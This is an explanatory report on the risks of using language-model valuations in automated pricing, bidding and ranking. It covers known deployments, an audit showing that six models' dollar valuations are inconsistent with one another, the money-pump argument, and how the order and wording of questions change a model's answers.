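# Risks of using language models for pricing, bidding and ranking decisions in automated systems

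## How a language model's answer becomes a price, a bid or a ranking

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. It learns from a very large body of writing, much of it about what things cost and what people like, so it can give a plausible figure when asked what a used phone or a hotel room is worth. Companies and researchers have begun to use these figures in automated systems, where software sends the model a question, reads the number in the reply, and uses it to set a price, place a bid, approve or reject a case, or rank a list. In some systems, nobody looks at the number before the software acts on it.

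That number is a valuation, which is how much an item is worth to a person or firm, usually in money. A buyer's valuation is usually their willingness to pay, the most they would give for the item rather than go without it.

Airlines, hotels and retailers were using pricing software decades before language models, as the UK Competition and Markets Authority noted in a blog post (summarised by a law firm on Mondaq in March 2026). Language models can also work from ordinary descriptions. *LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. The older system grouped products by attributes such as brand and model, and priced three iPhone 16s with the same storage at $870 each. The language-model system could use the sellers' remarks about the battery, and suggested $840 for the phone at 95% battery health, $780 for the one at 70% and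 $653 for the one with a dead battery. The drawback of this flexibility is that a model's answer can depend on the wording of the question as well as on the item.

### Three stages

A language model's answer becomes a price, bid or ranking in three stages. The model answers a question with a judgment, software converts the judgment into a value or score for each option, and a rule uses those values to make the decision. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar process as typical of research that uses language models to learn a person's preferences.

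The middle stage is sometimes trivial, as when the model returns "$150" and the software stores 150. In other designs, the software calculates the decision from the model's output. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a selection program in which the model reads a person's description of what they want and returns a weight for each attribute, such as price or travel time. The software, rather than the model, then scores each item. It rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, multiplies by the weights, adds up the results, and selects the item with the highest total. It then sends the model a full description of that item, in the original units, and prompts the model for better weights, repeating the process for a fixed number of rounds. Free-text details can affect the scores only by influencing the weights.

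A second version of the program doesn't use scores. The software draws random batches of items, so an item that is never drawn cannot win. The model selects one winner from each batch, and a final round among those winners determines the choice.

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model for an even narrower job. A person comments in plain language on the results of an experiment, and the model uses the comments to label which result in each pair the person would prefer. A statistical model then fits utilities (numbers that stand for how good each result is to that person) to the labels. It assumes that the probability of preferring result y to result y′ is Φ((g(y) − g(y′)) / (√2·λ)), where g is the utility, λ measures how noisy the labels are, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability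 near one. An optimiser uses the fitted utilities and their uncertainty to choose the next settings to try.

In an auction, the third stage is a bid. In *Large Language Models Empower Personalized Valuation in Auction*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to estimate a buyer's valuation from product descriptions and buyers' reviews. A bidding algorithm divides the valuation by one plus a multiplier, which it adjusts as it spends its budget, and caps the result at the money left. The bid then enters a simulated second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The original data contained prices but not buyers' valuations, so Sun and colleagues had GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, supply valuations for training. The trained model's accuracy is therefore measured against GPT-4's estimates.

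### An invented example: two hotel rooms

In this invented example, a system books hotel rooms for a traveller. Room X costs $120 a night and room Y costs $180. The system sends a language model the traveller's wishes and a description of each room, and the model estimates that the traveller would pay at most $150 for X and $200 for Y. The table shows four rules that could act on those estimates. For the last rule, suppose a seller of the rooms has the same estimates and uses them to set its prices.

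| Use | Rule | Room X | Room Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Order by valuation minus listed price | $30, first place | $20, second place |
| Cutoff | Book only if valuation exceeds price by $25 or more | Accept | Reject |
| Bid | Bid the full valuation in a second-price auction | $150 | $200 |
| Price | Charge $10 less than the valuation | $140 | $190 |

A small error in the model's answer always moves a price or a bid a little, but it usually leaves a cutoff decision or a ranking unchanged and occasionally reverses it. Suppose an error raises the model's answer for room Y from $200 to $204. The bid and the seller's price each go up by $4, while the booking decision and the ranking stay the same. At $205 room Y passes the cutoff, and above $210 it overtakes X.

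### Prompts, samples and queries

The prompt is the text that the software sends to the model, and it contains much more than the question. Jovine and colleagues build theirs from five parts: a role for the model ("You are a University registrar"), definitions of the attributes, the person's priorities in their own words, the items, and instructions on the form of the answer. For the hotel system, those instructions might be to give one dollar amount and no other text.

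The instruction about format matters because a program has to find a number in the reply. In trial runs with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, Ford and colleagues got a usable number from only 67.8% of calls when they limited replies to 400 tokens, the word fragments that models process. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, every call produced one. A live system needs a rule for replies without a usable number. Choosing that rule is a commercial decision, because keeping yesterday's price and withdrawing the item have different consequences.

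The same prompt can produce different replies because, at each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, and higher values give the others a better chance. A careful user therefore sends the same prompt several times and averages the answers, a method called repeated sampling. Ford and colleagues sent each of their questions 15 times, at temperature 1 where the provider's service accepted that setting, and each call included no earlier questions or answers. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, so averaging 15 replies cuts the error to about a quarter of that in a single reply.

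Ford and colleagues use two kinds of question. An item query describes one item, without a price, and asks for the most the person would pay for it. The $150 and $200 in the hotel example are answers to item queries. An offer-pair query describes two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between the two offers. The answer is positive if the second item could cost more and negative if it would have to cost less.

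The assumption of quasi-linear utility connects the two forms. It says that an offer's worth to a buyer is the value of the item minus its price. Room X is worth 150 − 120 = $30 to the invented traveller, and room Y is worth 200 − 180 = $20. If r is the change in Y's price that makes the offers equal, then 200 − (180 + r) = 150 − 120, which gives r = −10, so room Y would have to be $10 cheaper. The language model could still give a different answer to the offer-pair query. The assumption also doesn't cover every buyer, such as a traveller who values room Y at $200 but has only $160 to spend.

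### Adviser, component and agent

The same model can have more or less control over a decision, depending on the program around it. Some programs show the model's answer to a person as a suggestion, and the person decides. On Xianyu, for example, the pricing tool shows the seller a suggested price, and the seller either accepts it with one click or types in another.

When a language model is used as a component, it supplies one input to a larger program. Kobalczyk and colleagues chose this arrangement because language models used alone as optimisers generally lack reliable estimates of their own uncertainty and a disciplined way to balance trying new options against exploiting known ones. No one checks each label the language model produces, but the statistical model treats the labels as noisy, so one odd label has limited effect.

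A language model used as an agent makes repeated decisions on its own. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that set prices in simulated markets. It describes each agent by its deployment configuration, which is everything around the model that shapes its decisions: the prompt, the market history the agent receives, the prices it can choose, the form of its output, how often it acts, and the notes it carries from one decision to the next. In one configuration, the model receives the raw record of the last 100 periods, including rivals' prices, and returns a single price every period. If the software cannot find a valid price in the reply, it keeps the old price. In another configuration, the model receives a summary of how each price has performed and returns probabilities for 21 possible prices, which the software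 uses to draw prices for the next 25 periods. The two configurations produce different prices even when the underlying model is the same.

Several products that vendors call agents only propose changes for a person to approve, so they are advisers in the sense used here.

### What is known of present use

The best-documented live system suggests prices to sellers on Xianyu. Wang and colleagues report that it is fully deployed and serves millions of sellers a day. For each new product, the software retrieves similar listings from the previous 90 days. A language model compares them with the seller's description, then writes out its reasoning and a price. The software also measures how widely the model's probabilities were spread over possible tokens as it generated the price. If the spread exceeds a set limit, the seller gets no suggestion. For mobile phones, one setting of that limit kept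 suggestions for 70% of products, with a precision of 78%.

In a ten-day online test against the older system, the share of sellers who submitted the suggested price unchanged rose from 6% to 17%. The share of suggestions within 20% of the seller's final price rose from 40% to 72%, and the total value of sales rose by 0.7%. The shares within 20% may be inflated, because sellers who have just seen a suggestion may drift towards it. In an offline test on 72,561 listings, where sellers had already set their prices, the comparable shares were about 37% for the older system and 55% for the new one. Both tests also compare suggestions with the price sellers ask, which may differ from what buyers pay. Even with the new tool, 83% of sellers submitted a different price from the one suggested, so the system still relies heavily on human judgment.

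The evidence for a second live case is weaker. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case summaries, describes an e-commerce company whose tool recommends discounts to merchants. The company reports that merchants approve 60% of the recommendations without edits. According to the summary, there is no controlled evidence that the tool increased sales or the use of discounts.

Vendor blueprints, which are published designs that a shop can adapt, often with code, are more numerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one on 2 September 2026. Its merchant agent recommends prices and promotions from the store's own sales history, according to Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude*. Anthropic's *Commerce agent* explains that the agent holds each proposed price change as a staged change and shows it to the operator on a preview card. Salesforce's *get to know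 your merchant agent* describes a similar arrangement for promotions, which the user reviews before anything appears on the website. NVIDIA's *Agentic Commerce* offers an agent for "dynamic, real-time offers" that operates within the merchant's business rules, which appears looser than requiring approval of every change.

A blueprint is evidence of what a vendor built, but only weak evidence of how shops use it. The trade outlet eCommerceNews lists Shopify, Priceline and other large companies as building on Claude, but this does not prove that any of them uses it to set prices. The software company commercetools, an early user of Anthropic's blueprint, describes the approval step as a move towards autonomy and adds that "we're not there yet".

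The remaining systems are research prototypes. Jovine and colleagues tested theirs on flights, headphones and 4,938 university exam timetables, and compared its choices with rankings by people who knew each task well. Kobalczyk and colleagues worked with test problems such as car design and indoor temperature. Sun and colleagues simulated auctions, and Bichler and colleagues simulated markets.

The public record for 2026 contains little beyond this. The article on Mondaq describes modern pricing algorithms as "increasingly powered" by language models, but it names no company that uses one for pricing. The two live systems above deal with asking prices and discounts, and a person makes the final decision in both. It is not established whether firms already use a language model's valuations to place real bids, reject real applicants, order real shortlists or change shop prices without approval.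 Companies have little reason to publish such arrangements, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that there are none.

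## What it means for valuations to be inconsistent

Valuations are inconsistent when no single set of item values could have produced all of them. Inconsistency shows only when answers are compared with each other. A model that valued every hotel room at $7 would be useless for booking travel, but its answers could be perfectly consistent. Ford and colleagues define inconsistency exactly and use the definition to audit six current models.

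### One set of values behind every answer

The definition assumes quasi-linear utility, U(offer) = U(item) − price. Each item x has one dollar value, U(x), measured against buying nothing, and that value can be any number. A larger room need not be worth more, and a balcony need not add the same amount in every hotel, so unusual preferences alone cannot make a model's valuations inconsistent.

If U is the right set of values, it fixes what the average answer to each question should be:

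- For an item query about x, the average should be U(x), because at that price buying and not buying are equally good.
- For an offer-pair query that starts from item x at price p and asks about item y at price q, the average should be [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

A model is self-consistent on a list of questions if at least one set of values gives the right average for every question on the list. A model that is self-consistent on one list may still be inconsistent on a longer one.

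Two identities follow from the definition, and an auditor can check both without knowing U. The path identity concerns chains of comparisons. Write r(a, b) for the average answer to the offer-pair query from offer a to offer b, and let m be any third offer. Then

r(a, m) + r(m, b) = [U(m) − U(a)] + [U(b) − U(m)] = U(b) − U(a) = r(a, b).

The value of m cancels, as does the value of every intermediate offer on a longer path, so a direct comparison must equal the sum of the comparisons along any path between the same two offers. If the path returns to its starting point, the sum must be zero. Ford and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the answers around every loop add up to zero, some set of values reproduces all the answers about pairs of offers.

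The item-value identity connects the two kinds of question. Write v(x) for the average answer to the item query about x. For item x at price p and item y at price q,

r(a, b) = [v(y) − q] − [v(x) − p].

A direct comparison must therefore equal the difference between the two item values after subtracting each price.

Both identities apply to dollar amounts, so they are stricter than a requirement that preferences keep a stable order. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) defines a coherent preference as a stable ordering of the options that does not change with framing or with the method of asking. Suppose a model values the change from A to B at +$5, from B to C at +$5, and from A to C at +$50. The order is clear, with C above B and B above A, but the two smaller steps add up to $10, while the direct answer is $50. A program could safely use these answers to rank the three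 items, but not to set prices.

### Two answers about the same two rooms

In the invented hotel example, the item values ($150 for room X and $200 for room Y) exceed the listed prices ($120 and $180) by $30 for X and $20 for Y. X is therefore the better offer by $10, and the answer to the offer-pair query should be −$10. Suppose the model's average answer is +$15 instead, which means that Y could cost $15 more before the traveller stopped preferring it. The two methods differ by $25, and a developer who used item queries would book X while one who used the offer-pair query would book Y. Neither developer would see anything wrong in the output.

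The path identity can fail in the same example. If there is also a room Z at $150, the model's answers might be +$20 from X to Z and −$12 from Z to Y. These sum to +$8, but the direct question, from X to Y, gives +$15. Both results favour Y, so this $7 gap would change a price but not the booking.

Ford and colleagues measure inconsistency across a list of questions by finding the item values that give the smallest average squared miss from the answers. For the three answers $150, $200 and +$15, those values are about $141.67 for X and $208.33 for Y. Each answer then misses by $8.33, because the fit spreads the $25 gap between methods evenly over the three questions. The same model can therefore have a typical miss of $8 and a gap of $25, so readers of published figures need to know which one they are looking at. The fitted values favour Y by about $7, but this is a compromise between conflicting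 answers, not evidence of what the traveller wants.

### Buyers with tight budgets

Under quasi-linear utility, every dollar matters equally, however few the buyer has left. Real buyers don't behave like this when money is short. If a sensible person would break the identities, a model that imitates the person well should break them too, and an auditor would wrongly count this as a fault. Ford and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their definition excludes binding budgets, changes in a buyer's wealth, and cases where no amount of money makes up for the difference between two items. One of the renters they describe to the models wants more space while "staying within a reasonable rental budget", so the problem may arise in their own audit.

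This objection applies even to the hotel example. Suppose the traveller's satisfaction with a room adds to their satisfaction with the money left over, which grows with the logarithm of the amount, so that $10 matters far more to someone with $20 than to someone with $1,000. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so each room acts as a multiplier on the money left. Take a traveller with $210 who would pay at most $150 for X and $200 for Y. At those prices, having the room and the remaining money is worth the same to them as keeping the full $210, so the multiplier is 210/60 = 3.5 for X and 210/10 = 21 for Y. Room X at $120 leaves $90 and scores 3.5 × 90 = 315. Room Y at $195 leaves $15 and scores 21 × 15 = 315. The traveller is therefore indifferent when Y costs $15 more than its listed price, which is the answer that looked inconsistent.

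The same calculation for a traveller with $1,000 and the same two item values gives about −$8, close to the −$10 that quasi-linear utility predicts. The objection is therefore strong only when a purchase would use up most of the buyer's money, as rent may for a poor tenant. A $25 gap for a hotel room is hard to excuse unless the prompt describes a traveller who is nearly out of money.

### Noise, discrepancy and error

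Ford and colleagues write each answer as the sum of three parts: the answer implied by the best-fitting item values, a persistent discrepancy specific to the question, and sampling noise that varies between calls and averages zero. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the noise. If a model's answers to the offer-pair query centre on +$15, averaging a thousand of them will estimate that figure more precisely but won't move it closer to −$10.

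Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the item values are accurate for the traveller, so the correct answer is −$10, and that single answers to the offer-pair query scatter around +$15 with a standard deviation of $40. The average of n answers then has a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of √(25² + 40²/n). The last column of the table assumes the noise follows a bell curve.

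| Answers averaged | Noise remaining | Root-mean-square error | Chance of booking Y, the wrong room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $47 | 65% |
| 4 | $20 | $32 | 77% |
| 16 | $10 | $27 | 93% |
| 100 | $4 | $25 | over 99.9% |

Averaging the first 16 answers removes most of the avoidable error, and adding the next 84 reduces it by less than $2. But the bookings get worse, because noise in a single answer sometimes leads the system to the right room by luck, while with 100 answers it books the wrong one almost every time. People could easily mistake the close agreement between averages for reliability.

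Averaging helps even less with some models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, studied probabilities, which must satisfy their own identities. They showed models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. In one especially incoherent set of answers, the probabilities were 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the range next to it and 0.8167 for the two together, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. With GPT-OSS 120B, averaging up to five answers reduced the incoherence only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes. A model's answers can therefore be identical across repeated passes and still contradict one another, though the experiment doesn't show that this happens with prices.

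Being wrong about what the person wants is a separate problem, which a model can have without any noise or discrepancy. Suppose the model always answers $150, $200 and −$10, which are consistent with each other. The traveller needs a desk, only room Y has one, and the traveller would pay $260 for it. The system will still book room X every time. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that behaviour is coherent if some objective could account for it, and that objective may be a terrible one. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

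Research on models' own preferences has similar findings. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a single utility function accounts for models' choices more accurately as the models get larger. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences are rarely circular, but that their attitudes to risk differ enough for them to rank the same portfolios differently. At least one of those rankings must be wrong for a given investor, even if each model is consistent.

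Consistency is still some evidence of quality. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar compared, the more coherent ones also tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91. One plausible reason is that stronger models are better at both. A consistency test is therefore more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one.

People also give inconsistent valuations. Ford and colleagues note that the framing of a question is known to change what people say they would pay. A model that copied a person's conflicting answers would describe that person accurately, but software that needs one number would still have no good way to choose it.

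### The money pump

The money pump is the classic argument that inconsistency costs money. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to a 1955 work by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes about a man choosing between academic posts. In a version with invented figures, an agent that holds item A pays a trader $15 to swap A for B, $10 to swap B for C, and $5 to swap C for A. The agent then has A again but is $30 poorer, and the trader can start another round.

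That $30 is the sum around a loop, which must be zero under the path identity. The pump therefore works even on some agents whose preferences are not circular. Suppose the agent would still pay $15 to move from A to B and $10 to move from B to C, but now needs to be paid $5 to move from C back to A. It ranks C above B and B above A, so its preferences don't form a circle, but the trader still collects $25, pays out $5 and keeps $20 a round.

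A trader who can choose the form of the question needs only two items to profit from the agent. In the hotel example, the answer of +$15 implies that room Y is worth $75 more than room X, because the listed prices differ by $60. But the item values are $200 for Y and $150 for X, a difference of only $50. So the trader gives the agent Y in exchange for X and $75, then buys Y back for $200 and sells X back for $150. The agent has room X again and has lost $25.

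*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) stresses that the person asking a question chooses its form, and that this choice is not evidence about the right answer. It describes a model that has learned its training text perfectly and still gives the same statement a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in one context and (1 − ρ)/2 in another. A bettor who buys a bet on the statement at the lower probability and sells it at the higher one gains ρ whether or not the statement is true. If this reasoning carries over to prices, better imitation of human text will not by itself make a model's valuations consistent.

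Philosophers use the money pump to prove that circular preferences are irrational, which takes more premises than the story suggests. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets them out in detail. In plain terms, they are:

1. The agent's preferences stay the same throughout the trades.
2. An agent that prefers one item to another would pay at least some small amount to get it.
3. What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options that remain, so past trades don't count.
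4. The agent knows every offer in advance, and works out its present choice by predicting its later ones.
5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept for nothing.
6. The series of offers is possible, and preferences that force this mistake in any possible situation are irrational in every situation.

In the simple version, the fourth premise protects the agent. An agent that foresees all three swaps knows it would pay $5 at the end to turn C into A. Swapping B for C would therefore leave it with A after paying another $15 in total. The agent prefers to keep B, so it stops after one trade, with an item it likes better than A at a price it was willing to pay.

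Gustafsson's answer is a different series of offers, the Upfront Money Pump. Adapted to the same agent, it starts with an offer to end all dealings for $4 and leave the agent with A. If the agent declines, the trader will offer a free swap of A for C, and if it declines that too, a free swap of A for B. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers B to A. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between C and B, and it would take C. At the first, it is choosing between keeping A for $4 and getting C for free. It prefers A to C by $5, so it pays. It could have kept A for free by declining every offer, but its preferences would have led it to accept a later one.

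A company worried about losses doesn't need most of these premises. Gustafsson's conclusion is about whether circular preferences are rational, not whether they are likely to do harm. To lose money in practice, a system with such preferences only has to give the same answers each time, act on each one separately, and meet someone who offers the right trades. *A confusion about preference orderings*, an online discussion, points out that the items must also be tradeable. For example, a system can swap hotel bookings back and forth before the stay, but not afterwards.

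### Objections, and systems that treat each call afresh

The most natural objection is that an agent would notice the pump and stop trading. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online forum post, gives a version of this reply, in which an agent that knows about the pump will refuse even a trade it would welcome in isolation, because it cares about where it ends up. Gustafsson rejects this as a defence of the preferences. The earlier payments are sunk costs, so if the agent still prefers the next swap, its preferences give it no reason to refuse. An agent that escapes by changing its preferences has conceded that the old ones were faulty. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) takes a middle position, that traders cannot exploit someone who sticks to a plan but rationality doesn't require anyone to do so. As Levy notes, these replies show how to avoid exploitation but don't correct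 the fault that makes it possible.

Avoiding exploitation would be enough for a company, but a system that handles each call separately has no way to do it. Its pricing component has no record that it sold the same item an hour ago, and it can't follow a plan that isn't in its input. A person who loses $30 will probably become suspicious by the second round, but this component will answer in round 50 as it did in round one. Random variation in its answers doesn't protect it either, because a trader who can repeat a request may wait for a favourable answer. Spending money doesn't change the system's answers as it would a person's, unless the software updates the budget in the prompt.

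The software around the model therefore has to track past trades and refuse bad ones. It could keep a ledger and block any trade that would return the system to an item it had already held, with less money than before. An agent that carries notes or a market history from one decision to the next might also detect the pattern, though a customer who traded under several names would be harder to catch.

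Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that separate calls cause much of the incoherence, at least for one model. They asked GPT-OSS 120B each probability question in its own session, to imitate questions from different users. When they instead asked all 14 related questions in one prompt, the incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. A pricing system can rarely use this remedy in full, because it doesn't know in advance which questions customers will ask.

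Transaction costs are a stronger defence. A commenter in *Circular preferences don't lead to getting money pumped*, another online discussion, suspects that such costs usually prevent money pumps. In the $30 loop, any cost above $10 a trade removes the profit. How often costs remove the profit depends on the size of the inconsistency, which philosophical arguments don't establish. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, for instance, argues that any program that works by predicting the next word must have circular preferences, but a guaranteed loss of a tenth of a cent would hardly matter to a hotel.

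Andrews and Sarkar measure the size of a model's inconsistency by calculating the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against its probabilities, although nobody can actually place these bets. For GPT-OSS 120B, the profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked and reached 1% in only 6 of 100 cases, so a 1% fee would have stopped nearly all of the betting. For Mistral Small 3.2, it averaged about 20%, which is more than any ordinary fee. Transaction costs also vary with the goods. For example, sending back a sofa costs more than cancelling a flexible hotel booking, which is almost free.

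The last objection is that few people run money pumps. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. It is relevant to a company, though, because fewer exploiters mean smaller expected losses. No one has established that anyone has pumped a commercial pricing system this way, although Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) that constructs such trades against language models. Doing so may take little skill. Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, describes the exploiter in these arguments as a bookie who knows no more than the victim. If a system has no memory, a trader can find the useful gaps by asking, and customers who bargain with a selling agent have the opportunity and motive to do so.

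The inconsistency affects ordinary decisions even if no such trader ever appears. When the booking system chooses room X after one kind of question and room Y after another, the developer's choice of wording determines which room the traveller gets. This can happen whenever the gap between the two methods is larger than the difference in value between the rooms, so the harm depends on how large the gaps are in the models that companies use.

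## How inconsistent the valuations of current models are

The gaps are large in all six models that Ford and colleagues audited: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.6 27B and GPT-OSS 120B. No model passed the audit, which tested whether one set of item values could account for the average answers. The typical miss was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotel rooms. Other experiments have found that the order of the options, the length of a description and a price suggested by a colleague can also change a model's valuations.

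### How the audit worked

In an August 2026 paper, Ford and colleagues wrote descriptions of 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms. The flights differed in travel time and airline, and the apartments in size, commute, number of bedrooms and type of building. The hotel rooms differed only in their rating (0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars), and each appeared at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night. For each kind of item, the researchers wrote three short statements of what a customer wants, such as "Keeping the nightly price low is my main priority." They gave every model nine groups of questions, one for each statement.

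Each model answered 300 questions 15 times each, for a total of 4,500 answers. The questions comprised 60 item queries and 240 offer-pair queries. The offer-pair queries covered 48 comparisons between two offers, with five questions per comparison. One question compared the two offers directly, and the other four compared them through two different intermediate offers.

For each group, the researchers fitted item values to the average answers and measured the typical (root-mean-square) error of the fit. Even a self-consistent model would have an error above zero, because an average of 15 answers still contains some sampling noise. The researchers therefore had to work out how large the error would be from noise alone.

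They did this with a bootstrap, which reuses the observed answers to simulate new ones. For each question, they took the differences between the 15 answers and their average, drew 15 of these differences at random, allowing repeats, and added each one to the answer that the fitted item values imply. These artificial answers are about as noisy as the real ones but come from a model known to be self-consistent. The researchers then fitted new item values to the artificial answers, recorded the typical miss, and repeated the process 2,000 times.

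The p-value is roughly the share of simulated misses that are at least as large as the real one. A group failed if its p-value was 0.0056 or less, which is 0.05 divided by nine. With this limit, a model with nine self-consistent groups has at most a 5% chance of failing any of them.

### The size of the gaps

The table gives the typical miss as a percentage of the average listed price, which was about $370 for flights, $2,300 a month for apartments and $550 a night for hotels. The last two columns cover the 48 comparisons. "Disagree" means the item queries and the offer-pair query gave amounts that differed by more than sampling noise would plausibly explain. "Reversed" means the amounts clearly favoured opposite offers.

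| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Groups failed | Disagree | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 9 of 9 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 9 of 9 | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 9 of 9 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 9 of 9 | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 9 of 9 | 87.5% | 10.4% |
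| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 4 of 9 | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen failed the fewest groups, but it was not the most consistent model. Its typical misses for flights and hotels were the largest of the six. It passed five groups because its answers varied so much from call to call that noise could account for the misses. Ford and colleagues give a formula that makes this concrete. If a model is self-consistent and all its answers are equally noisy, the expected squared miss is

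((Q − r)/Q) × σ²/n,

where Q is the number of questions in the group, r the number of item values fitted, σ the standard deviation of single answers and n the number of answers per question. One of Qwen's apartment groups had a typical miss of $67 and passed easily, with a p-value of 0.38. With 39 questions, 21 item values and 15 answers each, a σ of about $380 a month would produce a miss of that size without any persistent discrepancy. A pass can therefore mean that a model is too noisy to judge.

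The same formula helps explain part of the hotel results. Fitting more item values to the same number of questions makes a miss smaller. The hotel groups had three values for 23 questions, while the flight groups had 19 for 38. This alone would make the hotel misses about 1.3 times as large as the flight misses, but they were four to nine times as large. Some of the rest may come from offers that no real customer would see, such as a half-star room at $1,000 a night. The objection about tight budgets is also strongest here, because a traveller who wants a low nightly price may not have $1,000 to spend.

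Item queries and offer-pair queries disagree too often for sampling noise to explain. If the two kinds of query agreed on average, noise would produce about two or three apparent disagreements in the 48 comparisons for each model, but each model had between 20 and 42. Many of the gaps were also large. Across the six models, 37 of the 72 hotel comparisons had a gap of at least a quarter of the price, even at the low end of its 95% confidence interval, compared with only nine of the 216 flight and apartment comparisons.

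### When a gap changes the choice

A gap matters most to a customer when it changes which offer the system picks. Ford and colleagues count a reversal only when the two methods give conflicting preferences and each estimate's 95% confidence interval excludes zero. They found reversals in 19 of 288 comparisons across all six models.

Twelve of the reversals involved flights, six involved apartments and only one involved hotels, although the hotel gaps were by far the largest. This is probably because the hotel offers differed more in value. A gap of $150 doesn't change the ranking if one offer is better by $400, but a gap of $20 can reverse the ranking of two similar flights. The reversal rates of 2% to 12% therefore depend on the pairs that the researchers chose, and a system that mostly compares close alternatives could have a higher rate.

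No single column is enough to choose a model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest typical miss for apartments but the most reversals overall. GPT-5.5's two methods disagreed in 40 of 48 comparisons but clearly favoured opposite offers in only one.

The audit also tested the path identity, under which a direct comparison should equal the sum of the comparisons along a path. Individual models broke it in 6% to 69% of cases, but the gaps were generally smaller and reversals were rare. A separate test split each of four simple changes, such as a larger apartment or a shorter flight, into more and more steps. For every model, the sum of the steps was further from the direct answer with eight or 16 steps than with two. GPT-OSS 120B's average gap rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with 16, while GPT-5.5's rose from 6% to 12%. Four changes are too few to establish a general rule, but the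 results are a reason not to value a large improvement by adding up many small ones.

### Limits of the audit

The items and the customers' statements were artificial, so the percentages don't describe any real market. Each kind of question had one fixed wording, and a different wording might widen or narrow the gap. Ford and colleagues compared five versions of the offer-pair query in pilot runs. They chose the one with the clearest instructions about plus and minus signs and the fewest unusable or absurd answers, and its consistency results were not a reason for the choice.

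The comparison between models is also uneven. For example, GPT-5.5 could reason privately before answering, while Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off. All the answers date from 27 and 28 July 2026, so the results may not apply to models released since then.

The audit's most important limit is that no people took part. When two methods disagree, at least one of them must be wrong about a customer whose preferences fit the quasi-linear assumption, but the audit can't show which. It also doesn't cover the yes-or-no questions that some systems ask instead of requesting an amount.

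### Order, wording and description

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, varied several things that the audit held fixed. They had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro act as assistants that make all of a user's decisions. Each model made 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, use of a smartphone, cancellation terms and price.

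The researchers inferred willingness to pay from the choices, since none of these questions asked for an amount of money. They used a statistical model in which the probability of choosing room A is exp(U_A) / (exp(U_A) + exp(U_B)). U is a room's total score, which adds up a weight for each of its features and a negative weight for its price. Dividing a feature's weight by the size of the price weight gives the willingness to pay for that feature, which is the price cut that would affect the choice as much as the feature does.

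The table shows three of the results in Hong Kong dollars, for prompts that said nothing about the user's tastes. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. The second figure in each cell comes from repeating the choices with the order of the two rooms reversed. The last column shows what people would pay for the same features at a Hong Kong hotel, according to a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues.

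| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |

Swapping the order of the rooms should not affect the valuations, but it cut Llama's value for the harbour view by more than half and tripled GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's value before the swap was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so part of that change may be noise. Gemini's values changed by less than 15%. The choice of model often mattered more than the order. For example, Llama's value for free cancellation was three to four times Gemini's.

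These changes come partly from a position effect, a change in a model's choice caused only by an option's place in the list or prompt. All three models showed this effect in at least one of the two orders. Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models but excluded them from the analysis because they had strong position effects, made choices the features couldn't explain, or seemed to prefer higher prices. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, always picked the first room.

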